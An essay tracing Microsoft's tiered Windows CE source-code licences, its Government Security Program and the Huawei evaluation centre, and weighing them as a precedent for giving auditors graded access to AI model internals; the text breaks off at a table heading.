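# Windows CE's tiered source access as a precedent for graded auditor access to AI model internals

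## The comparison between Windows CE and AI audits, stated as an argument

Windows CE was Microsoft's operating system for small and specialised devices, at first handheld computers and later cash registers, factory controllers, car systems and television boxes. Microsoft released the first version in 1996 and the last in 2013. The system was proprietary, so nobody could lawfully copy or change it without a licence. From 2001, though, Microsoft licensed the source code in tiers. Some licensees could read the code, and others could also change it and sell devices that ran the changed version. Microsoft released some pieces to outsiders only in compiled form.

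The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly keep them closed too, while insurers, customers and governments want outsiders to check them. Auditors who see only a model's outputs may see too little, but giving them the whole model risks theft. Microsoft seems to have found workable levels of access in between for Windows CE, and the question is whether AI auditors can learn anything from it.

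### Source code, binaries and the device makers

Here is a three-line program in the language C, for a device with a thermometer and a fan:

```
int temp = read_sensor();
if (temp > 80)
    fan_on();
```

This is source code, which a person can read and change. Before a processor can run it, a program called a compiler must translate it into a binary, a string of numbers that the processor executes. On an Intel-type processor, the middle line typically becomes 83 F8 50 7E 05, which amounts to "compare the value with 80 and, if it is no greater, skip the next instruction" (50 is 80 in the base-16 notation that programmers use for binaries). The fan behaves the same, but the binary no longer contains the word "temp" or any note the programmer left about why the limit is 80 and not 70. An expert could work out the comparison from these five numbers in a minute, but doing that for an entire operating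 system would have taken too long for a product schedule in 2001.

Suppose a manufacturer buys a sensor that reports tenths of a degree. Someone with the source can change 80 to 800 and recompile, but someone with only the binary has to find the right number among millions, and then move everything after it because 800 does not fit in the single byte that held 80.

Makers of Windows CE devices, known as original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), had this sort of problem all the time. Their devices varied much more than desktop computers do. Microsoft's *Welcome to Windows CE 5.0* describes the typical device as having one specific use, often running disconnected from other computers, and needing a system that responds to its hardware within a predictable time. Its examples range from industrial controllers to cameras and interactive televisions. *Inside Microsoft Windows CE* (Murray, 1998),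 a book based on interviews with the developers, describes how Microsoft and the manufacturers divided the work of fitting the operating system to each new device. Microsoft adapted the kernel, the core of the system, to each type of processor and supplied it ready-made. The manufacturer wrote the layer between the kernel and its own hardware, usually by adapting sample code.

Manufacturers also wanted to read code they had no plan to change. When Microsoft (2003) announced a new source licence, it quoted Daron Underwood, an engineer at its partner VenturCom, a software firm. He said that access let developers open the "proverbial 'black box'" and watch what the system was doing to their own code and data. Another partner, DST Corp., credited the source with more stable drivers (the software that operates hardware) for its wireless modems. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published the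 same day, Craig Mundie, the executive who spoke for the policy, said manufacturers who had worked with an early version of Windows CE 4.0 had told the company that more source would cut their costs and get products out sooner. All of this is marketing material from firms that did business with Microsoft, so it is decent evidence of what licensees wanted but weaker evidence of how well the arrangement served them.

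The usual account of Windows CE is that manufacturers received source for the parts they had to adapt to their hardware, while some core components stayed binary-only because they needed no adapting. Scott Horn, who ran marketing for Microsoft's embedded systems group, gave a different reason. *Microsoft Downplays CE Shared Source Fears* (BetaNews, 2003) quotes him as saying of the most generous licence, "We give them everything we can provide," and he named certain drivers from other companies as the exceptions. On his account, a part stayed closed because Microsoft had no right to distribute it, whether or not anyone needed it. Both accounts may be true, of different tiers or different years, but the argument below relies on the first.

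### What a model consists of and what an audit is for

A trained AI model is mostly numbers. A toy model for sorting e-mail might take in the number of links in a message and a 1 or a 0 for whether the recipient knows the sender. It multiplies the first by 1.5 and the second by −4, adds the results, and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. Two links from a stranger give 3, which is spam, while two links from a friend give −1, which is not. The model's weights are 1.5 and −4. A training procedure set them by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them until the outputs fitted a set of examples. The totals 3 and −1 are activations, numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, which differ with every input. Large models have billions of weights or more, arranged in many layers, with the activations of one layer feeding the next.

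The code that runs such a model is ordinary software that repeatedly multiplies and adds, and there is very little of it compared with the weights. If the signs of the two weights in the toy model were flipped, the same code would block friends and let strangers' links through. So an outsider who reads the code learns how the model computes but almost nothing about what it will do. This makes it hard to say what a model's "source code" is. The weights resemble a binary because a machine runs them and people cannot read them, but they also resemble source code because anyone who has them can alter the model by training it further. Researchers use the term "model internals" for the weights, the activations, the architecture (how the layers fit together) and the gradients (how much a small change to each weight would change a result).

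An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against evidence or a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest recent proposal for auditing models at or near the state of the art. Auditors would verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company says it used in training, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against safety and security standards. Both tasks require information that the company does not publish.

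An audit gives assurance, or justified confidence, to people who took no part in it. An insurer or a hospital will never look inside the model, so it relies on the auditor having seen enough. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust to a highest level where the auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the first level and judge the top two not yet feasible.

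They also argue that an auditor's access should be proportional to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it aims for. They make this case for graded access without relying on Windows CE. Their precedents are the financial auditors, prospective buyers, hired hackers and product-testing laboratories with whom companies already share secrets under controlled terms. Windows CE might add a case in which one owner offered different parties different levels of access to a single technical product at the same time.

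### The argument

No published author seems to have drawn this comparison, so the argument below is one that someone who found the precedent persuasive could make.

1. An owner can give different parties different depths of access to one closed product without publishing it.
2. The owner can set each party's depth by that party's task.
3. No party needs, for its task, what the owner withholds from it.
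4. Auditing an AI system is a task of the same kind.
5. An AI system divides in the same way as Windows CE did.

Therefore, owners of AI systems can give auditors graded access that suffices for assurance.

The first two premises rest on what Microsoft did. Mundie (2001) introduced the policy in *Prepared Text of Remarks by Craig Mundie, Microsoft Senior Vice President*, where he spoke of "a spectrum of accessibility" that would let the company share code and keep its intellectual property. LinuxDevices' *Microsoft grants “full access” to Windows CE source* (2003) reported that, until April 2003, a manufacturer could use the source to find a fault in the system but could not ship a corrected version. An access tier therefore sets what a party may see, what it may do with what it sees, and on what conditions, so "depth" covers more than how many files the party can open.

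The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The short account of Windows CE supports it, but Horn's remark does not obviously do so. If the premise were false, a manufacturer would also be more likely to notice than an auditor. A manufacturer who lacked a part it needed would find that the device failed or shipped late. But an auditor who lacked the one part that would have revealed a defect might write the same clean report as an auditor who had examined everything and found nothing.

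Whether auditing is a task "of the same kind" depends on which Windows CE task it is compared with. Microsoft's *Using Shared Source Code in an OS Design (Windows CE 5.0)* lists several uses for the code: understanding a component's inner design, diagnosing problems, and bringing the system to new hardware. The first two seem much like an auditor's work, but the third does not. The incentives also differ. Microsoft wanted its licensees to succeed because each device they sold was also a sale for Microsoft, whereas an auditor may have to report something the developer would prefer to keep quiet.

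Premise 5 depends on whether the parts of a model are separable, meaning that the owner can withhold one and an outsider can still understand and check the rest for the purpose at hand. Engineers design an operating system as a set of components, but nobody designed the weights of a neural network that way. The model may also be the wrong thing to divide. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole system or the company that runs it.

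Even the conclusion has a loose joint. Access that "suffices" for their first level of assurance could fall far short of the fourth.

### What a precedent can prove

A precedent is strongest as evidence against the claim that something cannot be done. If a developer says that a closed product must either stay wholly secret or become public, one counterexample refutes this, even if it has little in common with an AI model beyond being closed and valuable. Windows CE can therefore show, at most, that tiered access is workable.

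Using Windows CE as a precedent requires deciding how broadly to read the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates the problem with a 1932 British decision that held a manufacturer liable after a woman fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer containing a decomposing snail. The ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Similarly, Windows CE may be evidence about operating systems, software, or closed digital products in general. The argument needs the broadest reading, which a single case supports least. Unlike a court's precedent, which binds later courts even if it was a mistake, Microsoft's licensing terms matter only so far as there is reason to think that they worked and that the reason they worked also applies to AI audits.

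The step from "workable there" to "sufficient here" is an argument from analogy. In the standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out, one thing resembles another in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and so the second plausibly has it too. Such an argument can give very weak support for its conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited. The similarities were real, but he had no reason to think that those features make a planet habitable. The philosopher Mary Hesse called the likenesses between two cases horizontal relations and the connections inside each case vertical ones, and Reid's argument lacked the vertical ones. For Windows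 CE, the vertical question is why partial source was enough for a device maker, if it was. If the reason is that the maker could switch the device on and see whether it worked, then similarities between a software licence and an audit contract, however many there are, would not show that partial access is enough for an auditor.

Later rulings on the snail case show how one difference can outweigh many similarities. English courts extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. In another case, a defective crane was dangerous because of someone's negligence, just as the bottle and the lift had been. But the courts refused to extend the principle to the workman it injured, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

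In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and argues that the fit of each depends on how AI develops. The nuclear model may suit AI if dangerous AI turns out to need costly resources and physical equipment that someone can monitor, and the internet model may suit it if the risks prove minimal. The argument from Windows CE should likewise state each of its premises as a condition.

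The Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025) raises a different worry. It admits to reasoning by analogy regularly but considers the habit dangerous, more because analogies narrow what people can imagine than because they mislead. A source licence gives the licensee a copy of the code, so anyone who starts from Windows CE will tend to picture access to a model as a question of which files to hand over, and may never ask what an auditor could learn from a model that stays on the developer's own machines.

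## Access tiers: how Microsoft divided the Windows CE source code

In 2003 the chip designer ARM and the device maker Hitachi could both read and change nearly all of the Windows CE source code, but only Hitachi could sell a product that contained its changes. An access tier sets who qualifies, what they may see, what they may do with it, and what they owe the owner in return. Microsoft often changed one of these four terms while keeping others the same.

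The table gives the main stages. A derivative is a modified version of the code. A run-time licence let a manufacturer sell one device with Windows CE on it, for a fee.

| Stage | What a party could see | What it could do | Who qualified | What it owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001, Windows CE 3.0 | About 400,000 lines | Make and share derivatives for non-commercial purposes; consult the code for commercial work | Anyone who registered and accepted the licence | The same licence on any copies it passed on |
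| April 2003, Premium programme | Nearly all the code, except some that belonged to other companies | Make derivatives; manufacturers could also sell them | Manufacturers, chip makers and systems integrators | Run-time fees; rights to general improvements, and to new features after six months |
| June 2004, Windows CE 5.0 | 2.5 million lines | Make derivatives and sell them in compiled form | Any licensee | Run-time fees and promises about patents, but no changes |
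| November 2006, Windows CE 6.0 | 3.9 million lines, including the whole kernel | Make derivatives and sell them | Anyone, including people on a free trial | Run-time fees, but no changes |
| November 2006, Premium source | Most of the rest | Varied, under more restrictive licences | Buyers of 5,000 or more run-times in 34 countries, and some partners | Varied by licence |

### How the terms changed

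Manufacturers had received some source code earlier. In a 2006 blog post, *Why Windows CE Shared Source and Community Projects?*, Microsoft's Mike Hall traced the practice to 1997, when Windows CE 2.0 came with code for fitting the system to a piece of Hitachi hardware. The formal tiers began in July 2001, when Microsoft offered 400,000 lines of Windows CE 3.0 as a free download. Mundie gave that figure in the interview published by Microsoft (2003). He added that in January 2002 the company had opened more than 1.5 million lines of the next version, Windows CE .NET, including code from the kernel, file systems, networking software and shell (the desktop and menus users see).

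Anyone could download this code, but not anonymously. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft Shares Windows CE Source*, a downloader needed a Microsoft login and a copy of Platform Builder, the toolkit manufacturers used to build their own versions of the system. The login worried people because, if Microsoft kept a record of downloads, it could later sue a developer for writing similar code, even if he had never opened the files. Access could therefore be a legal risk, and a cautious programmer might have preferred not to have it.

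The Premium programme of April 2003 changed all four variables. Licensees could see much more than before, virtually all of the source code according to Directions on Microsoft's analyst report *CE Source Code Program Expanded* (2003). Manufacturers could now sell devices that ran their own modified versions. But only manufacturers, chip makers and systems integrators (firms that combine hardware and software for clients) could join, and Microsoft wanted rights to their changes. Microsoft also seems to have screened applicants by size and location, because LinuxDevices' *Microsoft eases “shared source” restrictions* (2004) reported that it had dropped geographic limits and a rule excluding companies without large recent purchases.

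How much a manufacturer gave up depended on what it had changed. BetaNews reported that general improvements, such as tuning the kernel to run faster on an ARM processor, became Microsoft's property. *Microsoft Adds Twist to New CE Source Code Program* (Galli, 2003) reports that Mundie described the terms more mildly, as a free sublicence. If a manufacturer wrote a feature to set its own product apart, it kept ownership, and Microsoft promised to leave the feature out of Windows CE for at least six months after receiving it. After that, Microsoft could use the feature without paying, while the manufacturer still paid Microsoft a royalty for every copy it shipped. A company that disliked these terms could keep its changes in-house or build the feature as a separate add-on without altering Microsoft's code.

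Critics thought the terms might kill interest in the programme, according to a ZDNet article excerpted in Linux Today's *Two on New Windows CE Open Source Program*. Horn, the marketing director, answered that Microsoft would rarely adopt a manufacturer's features anyway, because embedded devices differ so much. Microsoft dropped the duty to share changes in June 2004, after less than fifteen months. John Starkweather, a product manager, explained in *Microsoft Opens Source Code* (Wagner, 2004) that a manufacturer does not want its staunchest competitor to learn what is special about its product.

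From Windows CE 5.0 on, every licensee could sell modified versions and keep the modifications private. Microsoft (2004) also increased the shared code to more than 2.5 million lines. The Register (2004) compared the new terms to the licence of FreeBSD, a free operating system that companies may modify and sell without publishing anything. Unlike FreeBSD, Windows CE still carried a run-time fee for manufacturers, which started at about $3 a device. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes Another Step Toward More Open Licensing* (2004) wrongly likened the terms to "copyleft", which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to release the modified source.

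The licence that Microsoft (2004) issued for CE 5.0 also barred a company from distributing its version except in compiled form inside a Windows CE product. The company could not use the code, or information derived from it, for any project on a competing operating system. It promised not to enforce patents on anything it developed from the code against Microsoft or most of Microsoft's licensees, and it lost its licence if it sued anyone over patents in the code.

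Another clause barred licensees from using the source to find out whether anyone's patents covered features of Windows CE. An engineer could read a file to fix a driver but not to check whether it infringed a patent. This bears directly on auditing, because an owner can open its code and still forbid readers to look for a particular kind of problem, and a list of the files it opened would not show that restriction.

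In November 2006, Microsoft (2006) announced that the entire kernel of its new version, Windows CE 6.0, was open. Tech Monitor reported that the shared code grew by 56 percent, from 2.5 million to 3.9 million lines. Dr. Dobb's mistakenly gave 56 percent as the share of the kernel that had been open before. The actual earlier share is uncertain. Datamation's *Windows CE Gets a Refresh* reported that Microsoft had previously offered only portions of the kernel, but a help page from the distributor MDS Pacific, *Is Windows CE source code available?* (2011), lists the "full Kernel code" among the parts already open around version 4.2.

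According to LinuxDevices' *Microsoft opens full Windows CE kernel source* (2006), the 2006 release gave the whole kernel source even to people who had downloaded the free 180-day trial. Microsoft kept its Premium licences for the source of other parts of the system, and offered them in 34 countries to customers with 5,000 or more run-times, to certain partners, and to some of the outside experts it called "most valuable professionals". Microsoft therefore still restricted access to that source by volume and geography, two years after it had lifted such limits on the right to sell derivatives.

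### The parts Microsoft kept back

Starkweather estimated that Windows CE had between 5 and 10 million lines in total. By that estimate, the 2.5 million lines of 2004 were between a quarter and a half of the system. Horn told eWeek at the same launch that "the majority of the code is out there", which can be true only if he was counting something else, perhaps only Microsoft's own code. Wagner's article seems to attribute most of the remaining code to outside vendors and government bodies such as the National Security Agency, but the sentence is too garbled to rely on much.

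Horn named two kinds of code that general licensees did not get in 2004: code that Microsoft did not own, and some security code, such as the part that handled passwords for flash files. Tech Monitor's list of withheld code for 2006 has drivers from other companies and all of Internet Explorer.

By 2006 anyone could read and modify all of the Windows CE kernel, the most central part of the operating system, which Microsoft supplied ready-made. Some drivers stayed binary-only, even though drivers are closely tied to particular hardware. This record does not fit well with the usual account, in which core parts stayed binary-only because they needed no adapting. That account may better fit the years before 2001, when manufacturers received mainly sample code.

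Microsoft gave only Premium licensees a middle tier of source code, between the open parts and the parts that nobody outside the company could read. The clearest example is GWES, the graphics, windowing and events subsystem, which draws the windows on a device's screen and passes each tap or keystroke to the right program. Yao's *Explore The New Features In Windows Embedded CE 6.0* explains that in earlier versions GWES ran as a separate process that a device without a display could leave out.

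Microsoft's announcement for CE 5.0 listed "graphical user interfaces" among the open parts. That was true of the shell, but much less true of GWES. Microsoft's *Private Winceos COREOS Directory (Windows CE 5.0)* lists the folders of core code that came with the ordinary Shared Source release. There are folders for the kernel, the file systems and storage, but the GWES material consists only of header files and some drawing code. Microsoft's *GWES Overview (Windows Embedded CE 6.0)* (2010) names more than thirty components of the subsystem. Two of them, the window manager and the message queue (which holds taps and keystrokes until they are handled), have no folder in the CE 5.0 list.

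A manufacturer could easily need these parts. Say a shop assistant taps "pay" on a new cash register and nothing happens. The tap may have gone to a hidden window, or it may be stuck in the queue behind something else. A developer who has the source can trace the tap through the code to find where it went wrong, while one without it has to guess from experiments.

One developer made this complaint in a comment under Hall's 2006 post. He wrote that Microsoft had removed substantial source code between versions 3.0 and 4.2, that the parts he cared about were in GWES, and that problems there were now much harder to debug. He found it ironic that this had happened while Microsoft was promoting its new openness. By MDS Pacific's figures, the shared code grew over the same period from just over 400,000 lines to more than 2 million. If he was right, he was worse off even though Microsoft was sharing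 five times as much code, so a line count can't be used to tell whether the shared code includes the component someone needs.

Hall referred him to the Premium programme. That was a fair answer for developers who qualified, since Premium covered all the source except certain third-party files, according to MDS Pacific's *What if we have a problem and need to modify unshared CE* (2011). But in May 2007, a developer commenting on another of Hall's posts asked whether the "100%" in Microsoft's publicity for CE 6.0 included the missing GWES source. Hall answered that it meant 100 percent of the kernel, and again recommended Premium. The developer checked the conditions and found that his company did not qualify because it sold just under 5,000 devices a year. Hall added that even Premium did not include the whole operating system, because Microsoft had licensed parts of it from others.

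Yao describes how, in CE 6.0, Microsoft moved GWES and other system components into kernel mode, where code runs with the processor's highest privileges. Hall's answer implies that Microsoft still did not count GWES as part of "the kernel" when it opened the source.

### The dispute over "private" code

In the CE 5.0 documentation, Microsoft called the source that came with every installation "public code" and the additional source in the Shared Source package "private code". Despite the name, anyone could get private code by accepting the licence. Premium source was separate, and a company had to apply for it.

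Microsoft's documentation and its licence differed on what a manufacturer could do with private code. According to *Building a Run-Time Image Using Modified Shared Source Code (Windows CE 5.0)*, last updated in February 2006, developers could modify private code only for noncommercial purposes such as in-house debugging. They had to restore the original files and rebuild the system before selling a device. The June 2004 licence, however, let them sell modified versions, provided they had signed the usual royalty agreement.

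Platform Builder displayed a similar warning whenever someone compiled modified private code. In August 2006 a developer called Carsten quoted it to Hall and asked how it could be consistent with the licence. Hall replied that "the build warning is incorrect". He was almost certainly right, since the right to sell derivatives was the main news of the 2004 launch. Most likely, nobody had revised the old text. An earlier Microsoft help page, *Building a Platform Using Modified Shared Source Code*, has nearly the same instructions for building private code, and until 2004 a ban on selling the result would have applied to everyone outside the Premium programme.

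Because of this mistake, a manufacturer that trusted the manual would have removed its own bug fixes from a product before shipping it. Hall's correction did not reach every developer. Nine months later, the developer who asked about GWES also asked whether he could ignore the warning, and Hall's answer did not mention it. Microsoft also advised developers to check each file's copyright header for their rights to it, so a careful engineer had at least three texts to reconcile. Licensees who underestimate their rights may not use them fully, and for two years or more some Windows CE licensees had reason to underestimate theirs.

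### How far need explains the tiers

Premise 1 was that an owner can tier access to a closed product without publishing it. Microsoft did so for at least six years, and manufacturers sold products that relied on that access. The general tier is weak evidence, though, because it was not very closed. More than 250,000 people had downloaded the code by June 2004, and after that Microsoft was protected by the licence, since the code was hardly secret. The Premium tier is the better precedent for a developer that worries about theft, because it held deeper code and Microsoft chose who could read it. It shows that an owner can run such a tier alongside a more open one, which is all the premise requires.

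Premise 2 was that the owner can set each party's depth of access by that party's task. Some of Microsoft's terms follow the task. Chip makers did not sell finished devices, so they had less use for the right to ship modified code, and Microsoft did not give them that right in 2003. Hall also cited developers' tasks to explain why Microsoft shared the Windows CE code at all. Developers had to port Windows CE to each new hardware design, and for that they needed to see the code at work, whereas desktop Windows and the version of Windows XP that Microsoft sold for embedded devices ran on standard PC hardware.

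But need cannot explain the cut-off of 5,000 devices a year or the limit to 34 countries. A company that sold 4,900 devices a year had the same debugging to do as one that sold 5,100, but only the larger company could apply for the Premium source as a customer. The cheapest run-time licence was $3 in 2004, so 5,000 licences came to $15,000, a small sum for Microsoft. Ownership explains more of the gaps, since Microsoft could not pass on source that belonged to another firm.

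Bargaining power explains much of the change over time. Manufacturers asked for more source and got the Premium programme, and Microsoft dropped the unpopular requirement to hand over changes. Manufacturers could make such demands because they could choose another operating system. The Associated Press' *Windows CE, Premium Source* (2003) described the Premium programme as an attempt to fend off Linux, and Directions on Microsoft listed competition with Linux as one of its purposes. In 2006 Tech Monitor called embedded Linux the most serious competitor to Windows CE and suggested that Microsoft wanted "equal boasting rights" on openness.

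Mukund Ghangurde, who managed the product at Microsoft, told Dr. Dobb's that the company had opened the kernel because manufacturers wanted to debug prototypes faster and cut their costs, not because of competition from Linux. The two explanations are hard to separate, because manufacturers had always wanted faster debugging but could press for it much harder once a rival system came with all its source. Wyse, which built devices on both systems, welcomed the open kernel for giving Windows CE manufacturers a freedom they already had with Linux.

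Desktop Windows offers a rough test, because Microsoft had the same lawyers and the same interest in protecting its code there. When Galli asked whether the company would extend the Premium terms to its desktop and server systems, Mundie said he did not expect it, citing "not a lot of market pressure" to do so. That favours competition as the explanation, but not conclusively, since desktop hardware was also more uniform and fewer customers needed to modify the system. Microsoft did not share the source of its embedded version of Windows XP on these terms either, although Linux was a threat in the embedded market. This could be because the hardware was uniform, or because the product was a cut-down version of desktop Windows, whose source was worth far more to Microsoft.

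Another difficulty is who decides what a task requires. In 2005 Mike Hall, in *Windows CE Using Shared Source*, asked readers of his blog what they did with the code. Six developers' answers survive. All but one or two had mainly read the code, typically while debugging something of their own, and three had never rebuilt any of it. This is a tiny sample of volunteers on a company blog, but their answers match what Microsoft's licensees had said in 2003. Someone who is debugging needs the source where the fault is, and he doesn't know where that is until he has looked. An owner who opened only the parts that needed adapting would have misjudged what most of these developers' work required.

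Premise 2 is therefore true, but only in a limited sense. Microsoft could match access to tasks, and in some cases it did. But it also set access by sales volume, country and its contracts with other firms, and it became more generous when its customers had an alternative. An auditor has less leverage than a device manufacturer, since it buys nothing from the developer it examines and cannot threaten to build on Linux instead. None of the tiers was meant to let someone check Windows CE on behalf of others. Microsoft had a separate scheme, the Government Security Program, for governments that wanted to inspect its software for security.

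## Adapting and inspecting: what source access for security reviewers required

A manufacturer adapting an operating system wants a working device, while a security reviewer wants to know whether the system contains something harmful, such as a backdoor for spies. The two may read the same files, but a missing file affects them differently.

A cash register that runs Windows CE might have a card reader whose driver was written by another company. Microsoft did not release the source of such drivers, so the manufacturer and the reviewer both have only the binary. If the driver has an ordinary bug that makes it misread one card in fifty, and the manufacturer's testers swipe 200 cards, the chance that they see no failure is less than 2 percent (0.98^200). After the first failures, they know which component to ask about and can press the driver's maker for the source or a repair.

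Now suppose that someone planted a fault in the driver. It reads every card correctly, but when a certain sequence of eight bytes arrives over the network, it sends out the card numbers it has handled. Eight bytes can take 2⁶⁴ values, so a tester who tried a million a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. The manufacturer swipes its cards, sees nothing wrong and ships the product. The reviewer reads every line of source that Microsoft offers and also sees nothing wrong, because the fault is in code that Microsoft doesn't offer. The manufacturer has a cash register that works until someone sends the eight bytes, but the reviewer has wrongly answered the one question the review was meant to settle.

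The reviewer can state in its report that it did not examine the driver, and a careful reader will then discount the clean result. It can also put the binary through a disassembler, which turns the numbers back into processor instructions, and try to work out what they do. This is slow, but a driver is much smaller than an operating system.

A single organisation can both adapt source code and inspect it. A manufacturer may inspect Windows for planted code, for example, and a ministry may adapt it to its own network. Microsoft had separate programmes for the two jobs. When it launched the Government Security Program in January 2003, Mundie told a Microsoft interviewer that the scheme was for national agencies that conduct security reviews. He directed agencies that wanted source for support or development to the Shared Source programmes, which included the Windows CE licences. Austria's interior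 ministry had already taken the Shared Source route in December 2001, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code*.

### The Government Security Program

Microsoft (2003) announced the programme as a free service that would let governments check Windows for themselves. NATO and Atlas, an organisation acting for Russia's agency for government communications, were the first to sign. Atlas's director, Boris Girichev, said that the lack of source code had made Russian authorities less willing to use Microsoft products. According to ESJ's *Microsoft Opens Up Its Source Code* (2003), the programme was widely seen as an attempt to slow Linux.

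To join, a government had to be free of American trade embargoes and have intellectual property laws that satisfied Microsoft. About 60 countries met these conditions in 2003. A government did not have to be a Microsoft customer. More than 30 had signed by September 2004, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Microsoft's undated *Program Overview* puts membership at over 40 countries and international organisations, represented by more than 100 agencies.

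The date Windows CE joined the programme is less clear. ESJ listed it in January 2003, but Mundie's list that month had only Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. By September 2004, Microsoft (2004) included Windows CE among the systems whose source code governments could see.

In February 2004 a delegation of Taiwanese officials visited Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, and one of them recorded the questions and answers in *微軟公司政府資訊安全方案(GSP)研討參訪團* (黃, 2004). The delegates said they had found Windows 2000 and Windows XP on the GSP website, but not Windows CE. Microsoft's manager replied that the Windows CE source was already open to the relevant people, and that the website held Windows 2000 and later systems. He may have meant the ordinary Shared Source download. If so, at least one government's security reviewers got the same Windows CE files as any hobbyist, without the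 windowing code that Microsoft kept for Premium licensees.

The arrangements for the main versions of Windows were more elaborate. Officials used smart cards to log in to a secure website, Code Center Premium, and Taiwan's government received five cards. Officials could search and read the code on the site, but it stayed on Microsoft's servers. Internet News' *Microsoft Shares Source Code With MVPs* noted that users could print portions of it.

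Microsoft left three kinds of code off the website: the 3 percent of Windows that belonged to other companies, the cryptographic parts, and what it called high-value intellectual property. Officials could read these too, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft source code gets a look* (2003), but only on one- or two-week visits to Redmond. They could not modify any of the code.

So the governments could see more than most manufacturers but do less with it. In 2004, a company that made Windows CE devices could change the code and sell the result, but it had no access to other firms' drivers. A government official visiting Redmond could read other firms' code in desktop Windows but couldn't change any of it. Microsoft's access tiers therefore can't be ranked from lowest to highest. Microsoft let inspectors read the sensitive parts, which are a natural place to look for a back door, and protected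 itself by controlling the room where they read them.

Microsoft later built special rooms for reviewing its source code. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency collected data from the customers of American technology firms. Microsoft opened its first Transparency Center in Redmond the next year, and later opened others in Brussels, Singapore and Brasilia. Fortune's *How Microsoft Is Trying to Calm Fears About Spy ‘Back Doors’* (2016) described the Brasilia center, which had reinforced walls and a viewing room where visitors could not bring electronics. Visitors read copies of the code on computers cut off from the internet, and Microsoft deleted the copies afterwards. The e-mail and server products had as much as 50 million lines of code.

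A Microsoft director said that governments could "verify for themselves that there are no back doors", but Fortune reported that it was unclear at the opening whether visitors could run the deep analysis needed to find one. Microsoft's undated *Transparency Centers* page partly answers this by listing a search tool for source code, a disassembler, and any tools that visitors bring and Microsoft approves. Visits last from one day to two weeks, and Microsoft typically requires agencies to study the code online first so that they use the time well. Even in a two-week visit with ten working days, each member of a ten-person team would have to read 500,000 lines a day to cover all 50 million, so in practice the team must pick a few components and trust the rest.

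The centres opened after Microsoft had released its last version of Windows CE, and Windows CE is not among the products listed on the page. The centres are evidence of what security reviewers later asked for, but not of how anyone inspected Windows CE.

### Whether governments could compile the code

A reviewer who reads Microsoft's source code still has to check that it matches the binaries running on the ministry's computers. The direct way to check is to compile the source and compare the result with what Microsoft shipped. Early reports contradict each other on whether governments could compile the source.

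Microsoft representatives told ESJ that participants could view the source in a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, but could not compile or modify it. Route Fifty reported the same restrictions and added that participants could not disclose the code. But *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003), written by Directions on Microsoft analysts for their clients, says that agencies could "review and modify security features" in Windows.

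The most likely explanation comes from *Open-Source Windows?* (Delio, 2003), a Wired story. Salah Dandan, who managed the programme at Microsoft, told Delio that it had two kinds of licence. A "reference grant" let an agency read the code for security reviews. A "validation grant" let the agency's staff work with Microsoft to validate the code and add features, but Microsoft only permitted them to add customised cryptography. Wired later warned that it could not confirm some of the sources in Delio's stories, so her account needs support from another source.

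Microsoft's own documents support the view that the access was read-only. In the launch announcement, Microsoft offered governments a "code review tool", with cryptographic tools subject to export controls. It now describes the online service as "read-only" and lists preparing for a "national cryptography implementation" among the uses of the Transparency Centers. None of these documents gives a government a general right to compile Windows. Directions on Microsoft also came round to this view. *Office Source for Governments*, by its analyst Helm (2004), described the access as read-only. Most probably, governments could read nearly all of the Windows source, and some could add their own encryption, but none could compile the system themselves.

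Visitors to the Transparency Centers can come closer to verifying that the source code matches the shipped product. Microsoft lists a walkthrough of its build process (the steps that turn source into a finished product) and the assessment of individual binaries "to compare against shipped binaries". It does not explain who compiles the binaries for this comparison. If Microsoft's engineers do it while the visitors watch, the visitors still have to trust that Microsoft set up the machine honestly. Visitors would also have checked only some of the thousands of binaries in an installed copy of Windows.

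The Taiwanese visitors found two more gaps between the code they could read and the code they ran. Microsoft told 黃 and his colleagues that it had "cleaned" the source before putting it online, to remove anything that might make a bad impression. This probably meant removing rude programmers' comments, which a compiler ignores, but a reader of the cleaned version can't confirm that. The delegates also asked for hot fixes, the small urgent repairs that Microsoft issues between larger updates, but Microsoft said it usually didn't post them. A ministry that diligently installed hot fixes would therefore have run many that its own reviewers could not read.

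The problem was worse for Windows CE because Microsoft did not make the final product. Each manufacturer compiled its own version, and from 2004 manufacturers could keep their changes private. A government with all of Microsoft's source would still not have had the full source for a manufacturer's device, such as a cash register.

### The Huawei centre

The most thorough public record of source inspection concerns Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Huawei supplied much of the hardware in British phone and broadband networks, and the British government worried about what China might do with it. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where experts could examine its products on Britain's behalf.

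Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of the senior managers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was working independently of Huawei's headquarters.

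These figures come from the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, which covers 2019, and the 2021 edition, which covers 2020.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
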